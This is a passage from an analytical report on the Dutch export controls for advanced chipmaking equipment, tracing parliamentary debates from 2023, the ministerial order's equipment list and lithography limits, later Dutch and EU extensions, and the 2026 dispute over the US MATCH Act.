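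Eppink asked whether Schreinemacher favoured cooperation among countries that make chip machines, similar to that of oil exporters in OPEC. She pointed to the Wassenaar Arrangement as an existing forum and to talks with the United States, Japan, South Korea and EU members. She expected little progress in Wassenaar but did not say whether she wanted anything more. Eppink also asked whether Germany was restricting exports to China in the same way. She did not say, replying only that the Dutch measure covered Dutch technologies alone and that other EU member states could adopt it.

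He also doubted that officials should judge applications case by case. He suggested that a clear dividing line would create fewer grey areas and might better keep Dutch technology out of the wrong places. Schreinemacher answered that the risk differed between transactions, even within one country. Her defence is reasonable, because a fixed rule for a whole country would stop harmless sales there and might let through dangerous ones elsewhere. But she did not answer his point about clarity, much as Amhaouch's had gone unanswered in December.

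Schreinemacher denied that each licence would become a matter for international bargaining, writing that the Netherlands would judge every application nationally and on its merits. This did not rule out pressure from allies, and American officials had already influenced a Dutch licensing decision on EUV in 2019.

Schreinemacher replied that the order would have no end date, but that the government could withdraw it if it was no longer necessary. She did not promise a regular review, so a future minister would have to take the initiative to review it.

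When Eppink asked about widening the controls to more common technology, Schreinemacher repeated that the cabinet had chosen the equipment narrowly to avoid disrupting supply chains. But she wrote that the cabinet would consider additional measures if exports of more common technology turned out to threaten security. She gave no criteria for deciding this. ASML had reassured investors partly by pointing to the older immersion machines it could still sell, and the minister had now said publicly that the government might control more than it was planning to.

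### The committee debate of 24 May

The trade committee returned to the subject on 24 May, in a debate mainly about trade agreements (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023). Boutkan of Volt was worried about American power over ASML. The company's machines contain a small share of American technology, which gives the United States a legal basis for restricting their export even from the Netherlands. He asked whether the EU, rather than the Dutch government, would be responsible for responding to such a step, and whether Schreinemacher would use the EU's anti-coercion instrument, a law that allows the EU to retaliate against economic pressure. He described it as newly in place, but the EU did not formally adopt it until November.

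Schreinemacher replied that every country had its own export control policy, and that the Netherlands would first raise any countermeasures with the country responsible. She said the EU had various instruments and shared many security concerns with the United States. She did not say who would have the authority to respond or whether she would ask for the anti-coercion instrument, which was the central question for a party that wanted Europe to set its own course.

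She did respond indirectly to Tan's complaint about trade rules. She told the committee that countries always based such controls on national security because they had to comply with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Those rules contain an exception for essential security interests. This may be one reason she made security the starting point for all three aims, since a WTO member would find it harder to defend a restriction justified only by its technological lead.

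Boutkan also asked about the Dutch part of "the chip agreement" between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and whether the Dutch approach matched the one Japan had presented. Schreinemacher neither confirmed nor denied that there was an agreement. She said that Japan's list differed slightly because its industry made different products, and that the cabinet wanted its measures to be as consistent as possible with those of like-minded partners. In March she had mentioned only talks with unnamed partners. She also expected other EU countries to support the Dutch controls rather than adopt them. The timetable had not changed.

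Amhaouch asked whether the government had spoken to the Chinese ambassador, Tan, about his "somewhat intimidating" words. Hoekstra was visiting China at the time, and Amhaouch thought the two countries should resolve the tension. Schreinemacher did not answer the question in her first round of replies, so he asked again and demanded a plain answer. She then confirmed that the government had been in contact with Tan about his statements and had discussed the matter with China several times. She would not disclose what the two sides had said, and did not say whether the dispute was over.

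He had also asked whether Dutch companies in China could expect better treatment. She called the picture mixed. China still often favoured its own companies, she said, and although it had taken steps to protect intellectual property, a WTO case against it on that subject was under way.

No member who spoke that day asked her to abandon the controls. Klink, of the governing VVD, wanted the Netherlands to put national security first more often in its trade with China, and Romke de Jong of D66 wanted to reduce Dutch dependence on the country. Futselaar of the Socialist Party was more sceptical of the general mood. He saw China as a serious threat in many respects, but said that the United States also did most of what China did in economic policy, and that Chinese growth did not have to come at Dutch expense.

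## How the announcement became law and what followed, June 2023 to December 2026

Schreinemacher signed the ministerial order on 23 June 2023. The government published it on 30 June, shortly before parliament's summer recess, and it took effect on 1 September. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) presented it as the order she had announced on 8 March and again called the policy country-neutral. Schreinemacher added that the government had drafted the order, which gave companies a list of the controlled equipment, "as precisely as possible".

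### The equipment on the list

The annex covers six kinds of equipment. Schreinemacher's letter had given only lithography and deposition as examples.

| Equipment | Use | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Projecting the circuit pattern | Wavelength below 193 nm; or 193 nm and above, with a resolution of 45 nm or less and an overlay of 1.50 nm or less |
| Atomic layer deposition | Laying down metals that set the voltage at which a transistor switches | Can deposit titanium aluminium carbide; has several metal sources, one of them for aluminium |
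| Epitaxy | Growing layers of silicon or silicon-germanium | Has a chamber for cleaning the wafer; works at 685 °C or below |
| Plasma deposition | Filling the gaps between metal lines with insulating material | Leaves no voids in gaps less than 25 nm wide |
| EUV pellicles | Protecting the mask, the plate that carries the pattern, from dust | None |
| Equipment for making EUV pellicles | Producing these protective films | None |

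Exporters also need a licence for parts, accessories and software specially designed for the equipment, and for the technology needed to develop, produce or use it. The requirement therefore covers spare parts designed for a listed machine, a point Schreinemacher had left open in March. The order made no exception for existing contracts, so a manufacturer that had sold a listed machine but not shipped it by 1 September had to apply for a licence.

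Schreinemacher gave a more specific reason than in her letter when she wrote, in the explanatory note printed with the order in the Staatscourant, that chips with an advanced architecture could contribute to advanced weapons and weapons of mass destruction. She still gave no example. She justified the whole measure by public security and did not list technological leadership among the reasons. She may have left room for the wider aims by writing that uncontrolled exports could have "other, significant implications" for the long-term security of the Netherlands and its allies, but she did not say what these were.

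The government expected companies to apply for 24 licences at first and 20 a year after that. It estimated their initial administrative costs at between 188,000 and 334,000 euros. These figures fit the promise of a narrow measure, but they are a poor guide to the effect on trade because they leave out lost sales, and a single refusal could stop a very large order.

Two VVD members, Brekelmans and Klink, had already asked how the aims in the March letter fitted with a plant that KMWE, an Eindhoven supplier to ASML and Philips, was opening in China. Schreinemacher and Hoekstra replied on 4 July, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Brekelmans en Klink* (2023), that the new controls were very targeted and did not cover KMWE's products. The government could require a licence for dual-use machines or technology that a company sent to its Chinese plant, but it could not stop a Dutch company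 from opening a factory abroad if it broke no rules.

### The two limits for lithography machines

A DUV machine needs a licence under the order if it meets both a resolution limit and an overlay limit. The order defines resolution by a formula:

resolution = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ maximum numerical aperture

This gives about 52 nanometres for a dry machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 0.93. That is above the limit of 45, so the machine is not on the list. An immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35 comes out at about 36 nanometres, well within the limit. The limit therefore separates immersion DUV machines from dry ones.

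Overlay distinguishes the newer immersion machines from the older ones. It is the error in aligning a new pattern with one that the same machine has already printed on the wafer. This error matters especially when a pattern needs several exposures, since each can add to it.

ASML's NXT:2000i has an aperture of 1.35 and an overlay of about 1.4 nanometres, so it meets both limits and needs a licence. Its predecessor, the NXT:1980Di, has the same resolution but an overlay of about 1.6 nanometres, which kept it off the list. ASML had made the same distinction between the two models in March. The limits made it clearer to exporters which machines needed a licence than the phrase "most advanced" had, but machines on either side of the limits differ only in degree. A year later, the government acknowledged that the older machines could also help to make advanced chips.

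### The China debate of 6 July 2023

Six days after the order appeared, three committees of the House debated China with Schreinemacher, Hoekstra and the economic affairs minister, Micky Adriaansens. China had just announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two raw materials used in electronics. Eppink called this "tit for tat". He said China mined 97 per cent of the world's gallium and 68 per cent of its germanium.

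Futselaar of the Socialist Party said there might be consequences to telling ASML, partly at American urging, that it could not simply ship to China. He wanted the government to work out whether it was willing to accept them. Van der Lee, who spoke for GroenLinks and the Labour Party, supported the Dutch and American measures. He did not think the Chinese response was excessive, but asked what the cabinet thought.

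The sharpest disagreement was over whether the controls would weaken the Dutch position. Laurens Dassen of Volt pointed out that China depended on ASML's machines and asked whether the government could use this to secure raw materials for the energy transition. He feared that restrictions would reduce China's dependence on Europe while Europe still depended on China. Brekelmans replied that China was already trying to create its own ASML and would do so whatever the West restricted. Both could be right, since China may have wanted its own industry in any case, but Chinese toolmakers have a better chance of winning customers who cannot buy from ASML.

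Brekelmans also described the purpose more openly than Schreinemacher had, saying the restrictions were meant to slow China's development of military capabilities using the most advanced chips. He supported acting together with Japan and the United States. Eppink again raised the need for clear rules and asked Adriaansens for a legal definition of "dual-use" semiconductors. The order had given equipment makers measurable limits for their machines, but it did not define the chips.

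### The American rules of October 2023

In October 2023 the United States tightened the controls it had introduced a year earlier. American export law normally applies to a foreign product containing American parts only if those parts exceed a minimum share of its value. The new rules removed that minimum for certain DUV machines going to certain destinations. ASML could therefore need an American licence for an older immersion machine that it was free to export under Dutch law.

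Amhaouch raised this at question time on 24 October, citing a headline that the Netherlands had lost control over ASML's exports to China. He told the Tweede Kamer that members had earlier heard of a threshold of around 25 per cent, and that now a single American screw seemed to be enough. He asked whether Schreinemacher had agreed to the change or objected to it.

She answered that the United States had informed the Netherlands in outline. She said the Americans had made a different security analysis and were free to act on it, and that the rules affected only a few models and a limited number of destinations. She would not say whether she had objected, because she did not disclose diplomatic conversations. She said American law applied because ASML had a branch in the United States and used American parts.

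Hammelburg objected that the Netherlands had made clear agreements with the Americans, the South Koreans and the Japanese, and that the United States was now going much further on its own and taking away Dutch strategic autonomy. He asked for countermeasures. Schreinemacher replied that the American action was not economic coercion, so the EU's anti-coercion instrument could not apply, and that she would not want to use it anyway.

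Koekkoek argued that a country that dropped such a threshold was acting out of economic interest. Schreinemacher disagreed, saying that nothing in her talks with the Americans pointed to economic motives and that such motives would also break WTO rules. In November 2022, however, she had agreed with Volt that economic interests could lie behind a ban on DUV exports.

Amhaouch complained about a lack of reciprocity. The Americans decided whether a Dutch machine could go to China, he said, but did not ask The Hague or Brussels before an American company exported there. Schreinemacher did not want reciprocity, because the Netherlands did not want its own controls to apply outside its territory. She agreed that Europe should coordinate much better, but said that not all member states were eager to do this at European level and that they did not want to hand the power to the Commission. The Dutch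 government could still block the export of a listed machine, but it could no longer ensure that an export it had no objection to would go ahead.

### A longer Dutch list

The first extension came on 6 September 2024, under a new trade minister, Reinette Klever. She added immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, including the NXT:1980Di. According to her explanatory note in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), these machines could also be relevant to making chips for advanced military uses. She expected nine licence applications at first and five a year after that. Schreinemacher had left open the possibility of such an extension in April 2023.

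Klever did not mention the United States, although the American rules of October 2023 had covered the same range of overlay. The extension made the Dutch controls stricter, which brought them closer to the American ones. It also restricted some of the older machines that ASML had expected to keep selling freely. The order took effect the day after publication, whereas companies had had two months to prepare in 2023. Klever wrote that the government had involved the industry beforehand and had chosen the short interval to spare it considerable disadvantages.

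She extended the list again in January 2025, effective 1 April. The additions in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) include seven more kinds of deposition equipment, certain cleaning equipment, and software that optimises the patterns on DUV masks. They also include systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller, and others that measure alignment to within half a nanometre. Another entry covers equipment that raises the output of a listed lithography machine by at least 1 per cent, so the government could control some upgrades to machines that customers abroad already owned.

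Klever said the update was based on "the latest technological insights". She wrote, as Schreinemacher had in 2023, that the controls applied to a small part of the affected companies' product range. That may have been true each time, and each entry on the list was still technically precise, but the list had become much broader. The one that followed from Schreinemacher's letter covered a few steps in chipmaking, while the updated list also covered cleaning, measurement and inspection.

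### What the European Union took over

Schreinemacher had hoped to make the Dutch list part of European law, and much of it was. On 8 September 2025 the Commission adopted a new version of Annex I, which took effect on 15 November. It incorporated the Dutch list's lithography machines with an overlay of up to 1.50 nanometres, its EUV pellicles, and the three kinds of deposition equipment from 2023, including epitaxy. The Netherlands had already removed equipment for making pellicles from its own annex in 2024, and this was the only other equipment on the original list.

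State Secretary Aukje de Vries therefore removed these items from the national list. Her order, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), has a table matching each old Dutch code to its new European one. Customs converted existing licences without asking companies to apply again.

A company anywhere in the EU now needs a licence to export this equipment outside the EU. This requirement goes further than the Article 10 route in Schreinemacher's letter, but it came more than two and a half years later. It did not cover Klever's additions (the older immersion machines and everything she added in 2025), which stayed on the Dutch list. The difference matters little for lithography while ASML exports from the Netherlands, but a maker of inspection or cleaning equipment in another member state may face looser rules than a Dutch competitor.

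This change probably did not come through the Wassenaar Arrangement. The equipment was still on the Dutch list after the EU's annual update of Annex I in September 2023, and again in January 2025. De Vries attributed the change to the Commission's power to amend the annex and did not mention a decision by the Arrangement. The proposals are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Russia blocked them, as Schreinemacher had expected, or they failed for another reason.

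### The American bill of 2026

In April 2026, members of the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which put new pressure on the Dutch government's preference for judging each export separately. The bill would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their controls on DUV machines with American ones. If they did not, the United States would impose its own, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It would use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to foreign goods made with American technology.

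Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* that the bill would also bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. A servicing ban could matter more than a ban on new sales. Chinese memory makers had stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+, but without ASML's maintenance Chinese factories would begin to produce more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months. The Dutch controls also affect maintenance, but only case by case.

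The minister opposing the bill was Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, who had asked in December 2022 whether the cabinet had secretly agreed to American demands. In the China debate of July 2023 he had proposed an "economic Article 5", under which the EU, the United States and other allies would respond together to Chinese economic pressure. In June 2026 he signed a declaration in Washington to join Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, in the same week that the Netherlands was lobbying against the bill (Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

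By November the Dutch foreign ministry was calling the bill's reach beyond American territory "unacceptable". Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relayed Reuters and Bloomberg reports, said he was working with the Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU. Schreinemacher had rejected countermeasures in 2023, when the American rules affected only some models and destinations.

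The Dutch House also opposed the bill, and on the day of the debate it called on Congress not to pass it "in this form", according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026). A week later members decided to write directly to their American counterparts, an unusual step for a parliament, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026). The bill's supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to take up in December.
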